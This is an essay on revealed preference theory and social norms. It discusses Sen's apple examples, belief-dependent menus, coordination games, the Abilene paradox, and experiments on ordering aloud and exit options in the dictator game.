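Sen had raised the problem of duty much earlier, in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), using the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. If both follow a code against informing, neither confesses. An economist who infers their preferences from their choices would conclude that each cares about the other's sentence, when each may only be following the code.

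Sen's essay "Rational Fools" (1977) distinguishes two motives that such a reading treats as one. You act from *sympathy* when another person's situation affects your own welfare, and from *commitment* when you choose something you expect to leave you worse off than another option would. Someone who is sickened by hearing about torture feels sympathy, while someone who feels no worse off but thinks it is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it shows commitment. The essay argues against the view, which Sen took from the Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth, that self-interest drives every economic agent. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), a blog post about the essay, quotes Sen's alternative, that choice may reflect "a compromise among a variety of considerations", of which one's own welfare may be only one.

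"Rational Fools" has its own apple story, in which two boys find a large apple and a small one. A tells B to choose, B takes the large one, and A complains that this is unfair. B asks which one A would have taken, and A says the small one, of course. B replies that A has nothing to complain about, since that is the one A got. Sen observes that B would be right if A's choice had come from sympathy, because A would then have been glad to see B with the large apple. A's anger suggests commitment, meaning that he would have followed a rule of politeness even though this left him worse off, and expected B to do the same.

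The story also shows that we can look for commitment by seeing how people react when someone else chooses for them what they would have chosen themselves. *Sen's Apples*, which discusses this example, treats following a social norm to one's own disadvantage as one type of commitment.

Expected welfare may not be the best way to separate the two motives. Mark Peacock, in a paper on Sen's concept of sympathy, distinguishes them by the reason for acting. A diner might join friends to keep a promise and also expect to enjoy the evening. Sen's essay allows for this by counting an act as commitment even when it is also best for the person, provided the person would still have chosen it in some situation where it wasn't. To learn the diner's motive, an observer therefore has to ask whether the diner would still go if they expected the company to be dull.

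Philosophers disagree about whether commitment conflicts with a person's own preferences. Pettit, in *Construing Sen on Commitment*, asks how Sen can hold that people set their own goals aside when they act from commitment. On the usual model of agency, people act on what they want and what they believe about how to get it. If the diner decides to do what the friends want, doing so seems to have become one of the diner's goals. Pettit's explanation is that Sen reads the model unusually narrowly, as letting people deliberate only from standing goals that form an integrated system. On that reading, commitment looks like an exception to the model, though it may only involve forming a goal that wasn't in the system before.

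Hausman's definition also avoids the conflict, because it treats a preference as a total evaluation, which already includes promises and duties. In "Rational Fools", Sen objected that a single ranking has to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what they ought to do and actual choices, even though these can all differ.

Hausman can keep Sen's distinction by asking what the diner's total ranking is based on. Pettit's point is harder to dismiss, but a rule needn't work like a goal. A guest who leaves the last apple doesn't have to want fewer people to take last apples, and wouldn't take one herself to stop two others from doing so. We could still fit her behaviour into the usual model by saying that her goal is to follow the rule, but it is more natural to say that she chooses from a limited menu.

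### Putting the rule into the theory

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, turn the limited menu into a formal theory. They represent a norm as a list N of pairs (S, w), each of which means that the norm forbids choosing w from menu S. The permitted options on S are

A(S) = {w in S : (S, w) is not in N},

and every menu must have at least one. A set of choices is *norm-conditionally rationalizable* if there is a ranking under which the chooser always takes the permitted options that are at least as good as every other permitted option.

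For the apples, let S = {x, y} and T = {x, y, z}. The norm consists of the single pair (S, y), so the guest may choose only x from S but anything from T. Her choices fit a ranking that puts taking the apple y above taking nothing (x), and the apparent inconsistency disappears.

Bossert and Suzumura also change what a choice reveals, so that choosing x shows that x is at least as good as y only if the norm permitted y at the time. When the guest takes one of two apples, she reveals that she likes an apple at least as much as nothing, but leaving the last apple doesn't reveal how much she likes apples. They prove that choices fit some ranking exactly when the chooser takes, from each menu, every permitted option that her choices across all menus reveal to be at least as good as all the permitted options on that menu. If N is empty, this becomes the standard theory, which predicts from the guest's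 ranking that she will take the last apple.

Under this theory, if the diner regards walking out on friends as forbidden, going to the Mexican restaurant doesn't reveal a preference between the two evenings. An observer has to wait for a night when the diner feels free to do either.

But the observer has to know the norm from somewhere other than the choices. Bossert and Suzumura allow any norm that leaves at least one option on each menu. If observers could make up the norm, they could invent one that forbids everything the guest turned down, and any choices would then fit a ranking in which every option ties. Fully described options have the same emptiness problem. To avoid it here, we need evidence such as what people say about manners, or how they react when someone breaks a rule.

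Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, develop the description in which the rule changes the outcome. They start from pairs of an option and a menu. Choosing x from menu A is *indistinguishable* from choosing x from menu B if the two don't differ in any feature that the chooser's criteria refer to. Pairs that are indistinguishable from each other count as one option.

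Suppose a basket may hold from one to ten apples. If we distinguished apples by the number in their basket, there would be ten versions of taking an apple. For a guest who cares only about not taking the last apple, there are two, taking the only apple and taking one of several. Her choices can then be inconsistent. If she takes an apple from a basket of three but nothing from a basket of six, she violates the weak axiom, because she has chosen differently between the same two options, taking one of several apples and taking nothing.

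Which pairs to treat as the same depends on the rule. It might cover the last fruit of any kind, or only the last apple. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine a convention that applies only to mangoes, and only if there are older people at the table. A guest who leaves the last pear, but takes a pear when there are two, is consistent under the rule about any last fruit and inconsistent under the rule about apples. Redescribing the options restores the consistency conditions, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues think Sen's main point still holds, because we have to know what the guest is trying to do before we can say which options she has.

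They also distinguish manners from cases in which the options give the chooser information. In Sen's example, someone accepts an invitation to tea but stays at home if the host also offers cocaine, because the offer shows what sort of person the host is. The wish to avoid such people has nothing to do with menus, whereas the rule against taking the last apple can't be stated without mentioning what else is in the basket.

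A theory of manners can also avoid fitting everything by limiting how the menu affects choices. Hashidate and Yoshihara (2026), in *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving*, do this for people who divide money with someone else and don't always make the same choice. In their model, the menu affects these choices only through its most generous option, as judged by the chooser. They call this option's level the normative ceiling.

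Suppose you can keep $10 or split it equally. In the model's worked example, you keep everything with probability 0.715 and split with probability 0.285. Adding the option of giving all $10 away raises the ceiling and makes the probabilities less responsive to the money at stake. You now keep everything with probability 0.483, split with probability 0.322 and give everything away with probability 0.195. The equal split has become more likely, which violates a probabilistic counterpart of α. Under the model, this can happen only if the new option raises the ceiling, and only to the less selfish of the old options. If you could already give everything away, adding the equal split can't make keeping everything or giving everything away more likely, so evidence that it did would count against the model.

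### Do the apples refute the consistency conditions?

Baccelli separates two claims in Sen's 1993 paper. The negative claim is that every formal condition of consistent choice has exceptions where a rational person may break it. The positive claim is that a rational person must meet such a condition only given assumptions about their preferences. Baccelli argues that Sen's examples weaken the negative claim and strengthen the positive one.

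The greedy guest shows why the negative claim is in doubt. If we label slices of cake by their actual size, the guest breaks α repeatedly. If we label them by rank, from largest to smallest, the guest always takes the second, and α holds. This is not trivial, because the second-largest slice is on every menu with at least two slices and the guest might have chosen something else. Similarly, for the polite guest's purposes, the apple she takes from a basket of two is a second apple rather than the only one.

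Baccelli treats Sen's newspaper reader in a related way. Under an authoritarian regime, a liberal reader might read the official paper if a dissident one is also on sale, but read nothing if the official paper is the only one, because they object to having someone else make the choice. According to Baccelli, this reader really cares about which menu they face. Given a choice of menus, they would take the one that includes the dissident paper, and that choice doesn't violate α.

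These descriptions preserve α, but they can leave out useful information. We can't tell from "always takes the second-largest slice" what the guest will do if the host says manners don't matter tonight. In Bossert and Suzumura's terms, the guest prefers bigger slices and the norm forbids the biggest. This description fits the same choices and implies that the guest will take the biggest slice once the norm lapses. An observer who wants to know whether the guest is greedy or has moderate tastes therefore has a reason to treat the menu as limited by the norm, even though ranking the slices by position would make the choices consistent.

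To support the positive claim, Baccelli gives each of Sen's characters a twin who makes the same choices and has the same beliefs, but has different concerns. The polite guest's twin also takes nothing when there is one apple and an apple when there are two, but doesn't care about manners and so sees no difference between taking the last apple and taking one of two. Only the guest's choices are coherent, although both took the same things.

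So the guest's preferences determine which option she takes, and they also help to determine whether the only apple in the first basket and the same apple in the second are one option or two.

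## What must be known about a person's beliefs before a choice shows a preference?

Tony and Vincent are both having dinner at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio and believes that both restaurants are open. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes that it is closed. Francesco Guala (2019) uses this example in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* to show that people with different preferences can make the same choice if their beliefs also differ.

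If Tony is right, Vesuvio was not an option for him, and his choice reveals nothing about how he ranks the two restaurants. In Hausman's retelling, Tony is wrong, so both restaurants are options for both men. Both choose Bella Napoli and so reveal the same preference, although their actual preferences are opposite. If Tony learns of his mistake and goes to Vesuvio the next night, he violates the weak axiom even though his preference between the restaurants hasn't changed.

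The guest who politely leaves the last apple could make the same kind of mistake. If she doesn't notice a second apple under a napkin, an observer who has counted both will wrongly conclude that she doesn't want one.

Samuelson's theory avoided the problem by assuming that consumers know exactly what they are buying. Guala argues that without that assumption, anyone who wants to define preference purely by behaviour is caught in a circle. If we know that Tony thinks both restaurants are open, we can infer from his dinner at Bella Napoli that he prefers it, and if we know that he prefers Vesuvio, we can infer that he thinks Vesuvio is closed. But we can't infer either from his dinner alone.

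### A dinner that nobody wanted

People can also be wrong about what their companions want. *The Abilene Paradox* (Harvey, 1974) describes a hot July Sunday in Coleman, Texas, when Harvey, his wife and her parents were contentedly playing dominoes. His father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner. Harvey thought it was a terrible idea to drive through a dust storm in a car without air conditioning. But his wife said it sounded great, so he agreed and added that he hoped her mother wanted to go. Her mother said of course she did.

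After four hours and a bad meal, the four of them discovered that they would all rather have stayed at home. Three had gone because the others seemed keen, and the father-in-law had suggested the trip only because he thought the visitors might be bored.

Each of them thought the choice was between going to Abilene with people who wanted to go and disappointing those people. Of those two options, they may well have preferred to go. But they actually gave up an afternoon everybody was enjoying for a trip nobody wanted. If preferring A to B means giving up B to get A, they preferred the trip to the afternoon. Psy-Kosh's appeal to total states doesn't prevent this result, because "going to Abilene when nobody wants to" is a total state.

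The same thing can happen to the diner who would rather eat whatever the friends want. Suppose the friends want Italian but are too polite to say so, and the diner thinks they want Mexican. The diner chooses Mexican to please them, and so gives up the evening the diner ranks highest, Italian food with friends who want it. An observer who recorded both total states correctly, including what the friends wanted, would infer the reverse of the diner's ranking from this choice.

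Harvey attributes such episodes more to anxiety than to ignorance. He writes mainly about organisations, which he says often act against what their members want. At one company, the president, the vice-president for research and the research manager each told a consultant privately that a costly project would fail, then praised it in a meeting and voted to continue it. Harvey argues that such people know what needs to be done but imagine disasters if they say so. This explanation still depends on what they believe. The vice-president thought he would probably be fired for questioning the project, because he didn't know that the president had doubts too. His vote shows that he preferred a failing project to losing his job, not that he preferred continuing the project to cancelling it.

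### The menu as the chooser sees it

Thoma defends revealed preference theory by arguing that we have to describe people's options in a way that fits their beliefs. If Tony thinks that Vesuvio is closed, we should leave it off his menu, and then his choice of Bella Napoli no longer reveals that he ranks it above Vesuvio. Preference is still a matter of what people choose or would choose.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the two conditions that Thoma places on these descriptions. A description must be consistent with what the chooser believes about the available actions and their consequences, provided those beliefs are consistent with each other. It must also include any feature of the situation that affects the choice. A feature affects the choice if, in some situations, the chooser would choose differently depending on whether they thought it was present.

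This works well for the trip to Abilene. Harvey thought he was choosing between a trip with three enthusiastic relatives and an afternoon at home with three disappointed ones, and he chose the trip. His choice doesn't reveal a preference for a trip that nobody wants.

Guala objects that bringing in beliefs defeats the purpose of the theory, which was to do without psychological concepts. That is a serious objection for anyone who wants to eliminate the mind from economics, but Thoma's aim is to let economists leave open what causes people's choices. People choose out of habit, impulse, obligation or careful calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these work. If preferences are patterns of choice, an economist can use the same theory whatever the causes are.

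Hausman replies that Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice. Vincent chooses Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Vesuvio, while Tony chooses it believing he couldn't. Nobody can tell these choices apart by watching the two men walk in. Hausman also argues that to work out what people believe, economists have to make assumptions about what those people want, in the mental sense that Thoma tries to avoid. He allows that Thoma could answer that economists don't need their own account of how to find out what people believe.

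His third reply concerns choices people have never made. Hausman has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, but we can't infer from this which he prefers. If preferring the toast means that he *would* choose it, then his preference is a present disposition to take the toast if he believes he can have either. Hausman holds that a disposition to choose, conditional on a hypothetical belief, is already a mental preference.

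This shows that the definition must mention the mind, which Thoma already accepts, but not that the disposition comes from a judgement that toast is better. Someone who reaches for the toast out of habit whenever they think there is some has the same disposition. Hausman may not need such a judgement either, on his restated definition of preference. The remaining dispute is whether the ranking causes the choice or is a summary of what the person would choose.

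Beck objects to the second of Thoma's conditions, which requires us to include features that affect the choice. The natural explanation for why some features affect the choice and others don't is that the chooser's preferences respond to some and not others. Tony's choice depends on whether he thinks Vesuvio is open, but not on whether he thinks its owner is left-handed, because he cares about getting dinner there and not about which hand the owner uses. Beck concludes that Thoma's condition implicitly relies on information about preferences.

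Thoma could reply that we can find out which features matter without asking why they do. We tell Tony that Vesuvio is open and see whether he changes direction, then tell him about the owner and see that he doesn't. Beck is right that someone who believes in mental preferences would look for the same information. But if the two approaches differ only in wording, as Beck suggests, that difference gives an economist who wants to predict Tony's choices no reason to prefer either.

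### When the chooser is unsure

Schwarz finds Thoma's first condition unclear. Suppose you know that one cup contains water and the other petrol, but you are wrong about which is which, and you take the petrol. "Taking a cup of water" and "taking a cup of petrol" both seem consistent with your beliefs about your options, but you don't prefer petrol. The description gives the right answer only if it says what you think is in each cup.

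Even knowing what you believe isn't enough if you have doubts. In Schwarz's main example, you prefer apples to bananas but suspect that the apple in front of you is made of wax. You believe neither that it is real nor that it is wax. Whether you take it depends on how confident you are that it is real and on how bad it would be to end up with a wax apple.

The same is true of Tony. Suppose dinner at Vesuvio is worth 10 to him, dinner at Bella Napoli 7 and a locked door 0, and that he won't have time to try both. If he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Vesuvio is open, walking there is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so he goes to Bella Napoli, although he prefers Vesuvio and thinks it is probably open. He will walk to Vesuvio only if he is more than 70 per cent confident that it is open. We can't correct his menu by leaving Vesuvio on it or taking it off.

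Savage's theory can represent this by treating each act as a gamble, with a result in each possible state of the world. Walking to Vesuvio leads to a good dinner if it is open and to a locked door if it isn't, and we weight each result by how probable Tony thinks it is. Thoma also allows options to be uncertain prospects of this kind, so degrees of belief don't refute limited mentalism. But they make it more demanding, because the observer needs to know how confident the chooser is.

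Choices can help us find out what Tony believes. We could offer him a choice between £10 if Vesuvio is open and £10 if a fair coin lands heads. If he chooses the coin, he presumably thinks that Vesuvio is less than 50 per cent likely to be open. Savage's theory generalises this method by deriving both probabilities and values from a person's preferences among many gambles. This only partly escapes Guala's circle, because we still have to assume that Tony wants £10 just as much whether or not the restaurant is open, and that he trusts us to pay.

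We also have to decide which gamble an act represents. Schwarz points out that we can't describe your option as "taking the apple", because that rules out the possibility that it is wax. We have to describe it as something like "taking the thing that looks like an apple", which you can do in either case. Similarly, Tony's option is walking to Vesuvio, not eating there. But preferences between acts described this way change with the chooser's information. Tony may prefer walking to Vesuvio at six o'clock, hear a rumour that it is closed, and prefer walking to Bella Napoli at seven, even though his taste in pizza hasn't changed.

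Schwarz thinks there may not always be a suitable description. You might give a small probability to your arms having just become paralysed, in which case you can't even take the thing that looks like an apple. This hardly matters if we want to know where Tony will eat, but it is a problem for a theory meant to define preferences for every chooser in every situation.

### Can a pattern of choices explain a choice?

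Some critics of revealed preference theory raise a further objection that applies even if we know all the chooser's beliefs. If preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, then "I chose it because I preferred it" seems to mean "I chose it because I chose it". Nothing can cause itself, so preferences could not cause choices.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes the wrong account of explanation. On a unificationist account, roughly, we explain things by showing that many facts fit a few general patterns. Saying that Tony prefers Vesuvio could then explain tonight's choice by connecting it with his choices on other nights, when he has different beliefs about which restaurants are open.

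Beck agrees that economists are better at explaining large sets of choices than single ones, but thinks they do this by limiting what could have produced those choices. Suppose we observe Thoma's coffee drinker only on days without important meetings. "She always prefers coffee to tea" adequately summarizes what we have seen, but it is false as a claim about what produces her choices, because an important meeting would make her choose tea. This is a good argument against identifying preferences with the choices people have actually made. It is weaker against Thoma's version, since someone who counts hypothetical choices can also say that the summary is false.

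Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, hold that preferences and beliefs are real mental states, as real as the electrons that physicists can't observe directly. They explain why Franz left his office to buy a cappuccino by saying that he wanted coffee and believed that Starbucks had some and his office didn't. They also distinguish the evidence for a theory from what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived. Similarly, economists could rely mainly on choices as evidence without holding that preferences are nothing more than choices.

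Dietrich and List think of a mental state as something that plays a certain role for an agent, whatever realises it. As Beck notes, this lets economists ignore the details of psychology, as Thoma wants them to. The advantages of treating the mind as a black box therefore don't favour either view.

If choices are only one kind of evidence, economists can also use what people say. The family's argument after the trip to Abilene is much better evidence of what they wanted than the trip itself. But before setting out, they had all said they wanted to go. An observer therefore has to decide which remarks to believe, and the later ones are more credible because by then nobody was trying to please the others.

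### Outcomes that no single player can choose

So far the chooser's beliefs have been about facts that were already settled, such as whether a restaurant was open. In a game, the outcome also depends on what someone else is about to do. Suppose the diner and a friend agreed to meet for dinner but forgot to say where, and their phones are dead. Each has to go to the Italian restaurant or the Mexican one and hope to find the other there. The diner cares only about food and company, and gives company 5 points, Italian food 3 and Mexican food 2. The friend is the same except for preferring Mexican food. In each cell, the diner's payoff comes first.

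| | Friend goes to the Italian | Friend goes to the Mexican |
|---|---|---|
| Diner goes to the Italian | 8, 7 | 3, 3 |
| Diner goes to the Mexican | 2, 2 | 7, 8 |

This is a coordination game, because each of them does best by going wherever the other goes.

Suppose the diner goes to the Mexican restaurant. If the diner was certain that the friend would be there, the choice shows that the diner prefers a Mexican meal with the friend to an Italian meal alone, by 7 to 3. But if the diner was certain that the friend would be at the Italian restaurant, the same choice shows a preference for Mexican food alone over Italian food with the friend. This diner doesn't have that preference, but someone trying to avoid the friend might.

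If the diner is unsure, let p be the diner's probability that the friend goes to the Mexican restaurant. Going to the Italian restaurant is worth 8(1 − p) + 3p = 8 − 5p, and going to the Mexican is worth 2(1 − p) + 7p = 2 + 5p. The diner goes to the Mexican restaurant when p is above 0.6 and to the Italian when it is below.

Suppose a kinder diner has the same tastes but also gains 3 points whenever the friend eats Mexican food, whether or not they eat together. This adds 3 to both of the diner's payoffs in the right-hand column. A Mexican meal together is now worth 10 and an Italian meal alone 6, while an Italian meal together is still worth 8 and a Mexican meal alone 2. Going to the Italian is worth 8 − 2p and going to the Mexican 2 + 8p, so this diner also switches at p = 0.6.

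The two diners therefore go to the same restaurant whatever they believe about the friend. But the first would rather meet at the Italian, by 8 to 7, and the second would rather meet at the Mexican, by 10 to 8. Even an observer who knew their exact beliefs could not tell from their moves in this game which meeting place each preferred. Neither can choose between the two meetings, because neither controls where the friend goes.

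*Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) makes the same point with a game in which both players prefer matching on one action to matching on another. Each match is an equilibrium, meaning neither player would gain by changing their action alone. Economists would call the first equilibrium better because both players prefer it, but no choice either player makes in the game reveals this preference.

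Games in which players take turns raise a similar difficulty. Suppose the diner picks a street and the friend then picks a restaurant on it. To pick a street, the diner has to predict what the friend would choose on each one and rank the results. Hausman argues that if preferences were only choices, the diner could have no preferences among the restaurants on a street, because the friend makes that choice.

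Psy-Kosh's definition can deal with some of this because it covers hypothetical choices. We can ask which restaurant each diner would pick if allowed to decide for the friend too. The first diner would pick the Italian and the kinder one the Mexican. But this question goes outside the original game and may change what we are asking about. As with Sen's comfortable chair, a considerate person could be happy to find the friend at the Italian restaurant but uncomfortable about having sent them there.

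Beliefs about other people can even determine which game someone is playing. In another of Guala's examples, neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony expects that nobody else will give and is sorry that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give even if everyone else did. As Beck interprets the case, only Tony faces a coordination game, and his regret is evidence of this. We could confirm it by convincing both men that their neighbours will give and seeing whether only Tony then gives, but his regret is a reason to expect that result before we try.

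### Tea cups and roller coasters

A commenter on *How Not to be Stupid* raised a harder problem about what people don't know when they choose. The commenter is afraid of roller coasters and so prefers the tea cups, a gentler fairground ride. After riding the tea cups, the commenter still prefers them and has no regrets. But if the commenter had ridden the roller coaster instead, they would have found it awesome and preferred it.

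Another reader replied that there are three outcomes, not two. You might ride the coaster and come to appreciate coasters, ride it and not come to appreciate them, or ride in the tea cups. If you rank the tea cups between the two coaster outcomes, whether to ride the coaster depends on how much you value coming to appreciate coasters and how likely that is.

In this reply, the coaster is like the wax apple. Suppose riding it and coming to love it is worth 10, the tea cups 6, and riding it without coming to love it 1. If r is the probability of coming to love it, the coaster's expected value is 10r + (1 − r), which is more than 6 only if r is above 5/9. A nervous person who puts the chance at 30 per cent chooses the tea cups. If someone drags them onto the coaster and they love it, they will choose it next time because they have learned that they love it, not because their ranking of the three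 outcomes has changed.

But the reply assumes that the nervous person already ranks "riding the coaster and coming to love it" above the tea cups. To test this, suppose the person becomes convinced that they will love the coaster if they ride it. If they now get on, they chose the tea cups earlier because they doubted they would love the coaster, and adding the change of taste to the outcome has solved the problem. If they still choose the tea cups, they rank them above riding the coaster and coming to love it, although they would reverse this ranking after the ride. The outcome already includes the change of taste, so adding it again can't remove the conflict between the two rankings.

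A third reader drew a similar distinction. If you wrongly expect your preferences to stay the same, an ideal theory can treat the change as a response to new information. It is less clear what to say if you know in advance that you will be glad of whichever option you choose. The reader wasn't sure that people could be in this position, but the guarantee seems to put the nervous person in it.

Psy-Kosh suggested that such a person may want to ride the coaster but be unable to make themselves do it. Alternatively, the change might be like an addictive drug, which you would enjoy after taking it but don't want to take. Psy-Kosh also imagined a pill that would make you enjoy committing genocide. You would be glad afterwards that you had taken it, but you refuse it because you don't want genocide now.

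The pill example shows that you needn't adopt a preference just because you would have it later. This doesn't mean the nervous person should stay in the tea cups, since learning to enjoy a roller coaster harms nobody and many people would welcome it. We also can't tell from the person's choice whether fear is stopping them from doing what they want or whether they don't want to become someone who loves coasters, because they turn down the guaranteed ride in both cases.

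## How often do people in company choose against their own taste?

A diner who follows friends into a Mexican restaurant may love Mexican food or merely put up with it, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. To find out, we can keep the two restaurants the same, change something about the company, and see whether the choice changes. Experimenters have done this with beer, money, charity collectors and social media. In the studies of beer, money and charity, between a quarter and a half of the people under social pressure seem to have chosen something they would rather have avoided. This range is rough because the studies measure different things, and all of them took place in the United States, several with students.

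### Keeping the food and changing the company

Jessica Taylor calls the general idea *conditional revealed preference*. On this view, a claim about what someone values has to predict what they would do in quite different situations, such as if they knew more or expected other people to behave differently. "The diner prefers Italian" may not predict tonight's dinner, but it predicts what the diner will do in at least four other situations.

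| What we change | What a diner who prefers Italian should do | What could mislead us |
|---|---|---|
| The diner eats alone | Go to the Italian restaurant | The diner likes Italian food only in company |
| Nobody can see the diner's choice | Vote for Italian in a secret ballot | The diner wants the friends to be happy, seen or unseen |
| The friends don't mind where they eat | Suggest Italian | The diner doesn't believe them |
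| Someone pays the diner to leave the group | Ask for less to eat Italian alone than to eat Mexican alone | The diner thinks it rude to leave for money |

Watching the diner eat alone is the simplest test, but it works only if taste doesn't change with company, which is the assumption of preferential independence again. If we watched someone eat alone who prefers Italian only in company, we would wrongly conclude that they gave up nothing by going along with their friends. Watching them choose for a group of friends who don't mind where they eat would give the right answer, because they would still be choosing a meal in company.

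In a secret ballot, the friends still eat together, but they can't see how each other voted. A diner who prefers Italian but has been going along with Mexican to look easygoing will vote for Italian. One who wants the friends to have the dinner they like will still vote for Mexican, and so will one who wants to feel considerate, because they know how they voted.

To find out whether diners are choosing against their own taste by asking what they would have to be paid to leave their company, we need two prices from each. The diner from table one values Mexican food with company at 7 and Italian food alone at 3, and so would want the equivalent of 4 points to leave and eat Italian food alone. A diner who gives Mexican food 3, Italian food 2 and company 3 would also want 4, because the same two evenings are worth 6 and 2. We can tell the two diners apart by also asking what they would want for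 leaving to eat Mexican food alone, since the first would want 5 and the second 3.

Experimenters can rarely repeat the same dinner with the same person, because the first dinner affects the second. So they usually assign people at random to different settings and compare the groups. This can show how much a setting changes choices on average, but not which people would have chosen differently in another setting.

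### Ordering aloud

Ariely and Levav (2000), in *Sequential Choice in Group Settings*, describe a brunch at which one of them was torn between pancakes and French toast, heard a companion order the pancakes, and ordered the French toast. To see whether other people do this, they collected 814 lunch orders, covering 2,202 diners, from tables of two or more at a Chinese restaurant in Durham, North Carolina. Diners chose from 25 lunches of the same size and price, and each got a separate portion, so nobody needed to order a different dish in order to share.

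They measured the variety at each table by

V = (number of different dishes − 1) / (number of diners − 1),

which is 0 if everyone orders the same dish and 1 if no two people do. For comparison, a computer shuffled the orders among tables of the same sizes a hundred times. The real tables averaged 0.952 and the shuffled ones 0.925, and none of the hundred shuffles produced as much variety as the real tables. The effect is small, though. Of the 428 tables with two diners, about 15 ordered the same dish twice, when chance alone would have produced about 25.

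Ariely and Levav didn't use people lunching alone as the comparison, because people who eat alone may like different food anyway. This is another reason to be cautious about inferring what someone eating with others would like from what solitary diners eat.

The lunch orders suggest that companions influence each other, but not that anyone gave up a favourite dish. To test for this, Ariely and Levav posed as waiters at a microbrewery and offered 100 tables free samples of four beers. At half the tables, customers ordered aloud, one at a time in a random sequence. At the other half, each customer marked a choice on a form without consulting anyone. Variety was 0.84 at the tables that ordered aloud and 0.46 at the others. Everyone then rated their beer from 0 to 10 and said whether they wished they had ordered a different one.

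| | Ordered privately | Ordered aloud, first | Ordered aloud, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average liking | 7.75 | 7.26 | about 6.4 |
| Wished for a different beer | 12% | 24% | 48% |

This is good evidence that the setting overrode people's taste. Those who ordered later enjoyed their beers less than people who ordered privately, and nearly half regretted their choice. If hearing a friend order the lager had simply made them want lager less, they should have enjoyed their own beers about as much as those people did. Envy of the different beers at the table might explain some of the disappointment, but probably not all, because the first person to order sat at the same table and was half as likely to regret the choice.

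The participants rated only the beer, so someone who chose a less tasty one to seem interesting may still have preferred that choice overall or, in Hausman's terms, ranked it highest in a total evaluation. A poor choice also matters little when the beer is a free sample, and people may insist on their favourite when they are paying for a whole meal.

In a third study, Ariely and Levav looked for the motives. Forty-five groups of business students tasted four wines, and then each student chose a full glass aloud, either from the same four wines or from four new ones. If people vary their orders to learn from each other, they should do so more with new wines. Variety was higher with the new wines (0.73 against 0.65), but the difference fell just short of conventional significance. Both figures were higher than in shuffled groups. Groups whose members scored higher on a questionnaire about the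 need to be unique also chose more varied wines. Again, the first student to choose liked the wine more than the others did (6.7 against 5.6).

These people chose something different from their companions, whereas the diner in the restaurant problem chooses something similar. Ariely and Levav expect the same people to conform in other ways. For example, people rarely order only a small salad when everyone else is having a main course. *Revisiting individual choices in group settings* (Quester and Steyer, 2010) examines how group opinion and unanimity can explain what an individual chooses. An observer who assumed that company always makes people conform would misread the beer orders, because a customer who asks for the pale ale just after a friend has ordered the lager may well prefer lager.

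### "Anywhere is fine"

We could ask the friends what they want, but people often decline to say. *Where Do You Want to Go for Dinner?* (Liu and Min, 2020) distinguishes requestors, who ask what the other person would like, from responders, who answer. Requestors usually want to hear a preference, but responders tend to say that anywhere is fine.

Korde and Langlois (2021), who summarise the research in an article with the same main title, explain that responders hope to seem agreeable. The pattern holds for restaurants, films and museums, and in groups as well as pairs. It weakens when the requestor has a strong preference, because the requestor is then happy for the responder not to express one. The easygoing answer can backfire, because requestors become less likely to invite the responder again and the responder's actual preference plays no part in the decision.

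Given Liu and Min's distinction, a polite "anywhere is fine" is poor evidence of indifference. But the distinction concerns what people say, not what they enjoy, so we can't use it to determine whether a responder's taste in food is the same in every setting.

Kim, Zwebner and colleagues (2023), in *You Must Have a Preference*, studied what happens to the person who has to choose when their companion expresses no preference. According to *'You must have a preference'* (2023), a news report on their six experiments, the chooser finds the decision harder and may even pick an option they like less. The friend who said "I don't care, you choose" believes this has made the decision easier. As the title suggests, the chooser may suspect that the friend is hiding a preference.

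In these experiments the chooser still has a favourite but passes it over, so this looks like another case of the setting overriding a taste. Such choices also complicate the test in which the friends don't mind where they eat. A diner who prefers Italian might hear "anywhere is fine", guess that the friends secretly want Mexican, and suggest Mexican. An observer who took the friends at their word would conclude that the diner prefers Mexican. The test would require convincing the diner that the friends really are indifferent, perhaps by having the friends fill in private forms before anyone mentions a restaurant.

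### Paying to leave quietly

Another way to find out whether people want to do something is to offer them a way to avoid it. In the *dictator game*, a standard experiment on generosity, one participant receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has to accept the decision. On average, people give away 20 to 30 per cent. If we go by their choices, many prefer sharing the money to keeping all of it.

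Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, gave 40 students $10 each to divide with a receiver. The students chose to give $2.40 on average. Then, before the receivers heard about the game, the experimenters offered each divider $9 to leave. If the divider left, the receiver would get nothing and would never know there had been money to share. Eleven of the 40 accepted.

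A ranking of the payments alone can't explain this. Someone who cares only about money should keep the whole $10, and someone who wants the stranger to have some should keep $9 and give away $1. The students who left could have done either, but they chose $9 for themselves and nothing for the stranger. By giving up a dollar, they made sure the stranger would not expect anything from them.

Dana and colleagues tested this explanation with 45 more dividers. Twenty-one played the same game, and the other 24 played a private version in which the receiver would get any gift as an unexplained extra payment for an earlier task. Nine of the 21 took the $9 and left, but only one of the 24 did. If people had left just because the experimenters offered the option, or to escape responsibility for the receiver, they should have left the private game as often.

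To explain why people leave, Dana and colleagues adapt a formula from research on tipping. Someone who starts with X dollars and gives away m has a utility of

X − m − a|l − m|,

where l is what they think the receiver expects and a is how much they mind departing from that expectation. Suppose that X is 10 and l is 5. A person with a = 2 gives $5, for a utility of 5, because keeping everything would be worth 10 − 10 = 0. A person with a = 0.5 keeps everything, for a utility of 7.5. But both would rather take $9 and leave, since a receiver who knows nothing about the game expects nothing. This may be why some people left after deciding to share and others after deciding not to.

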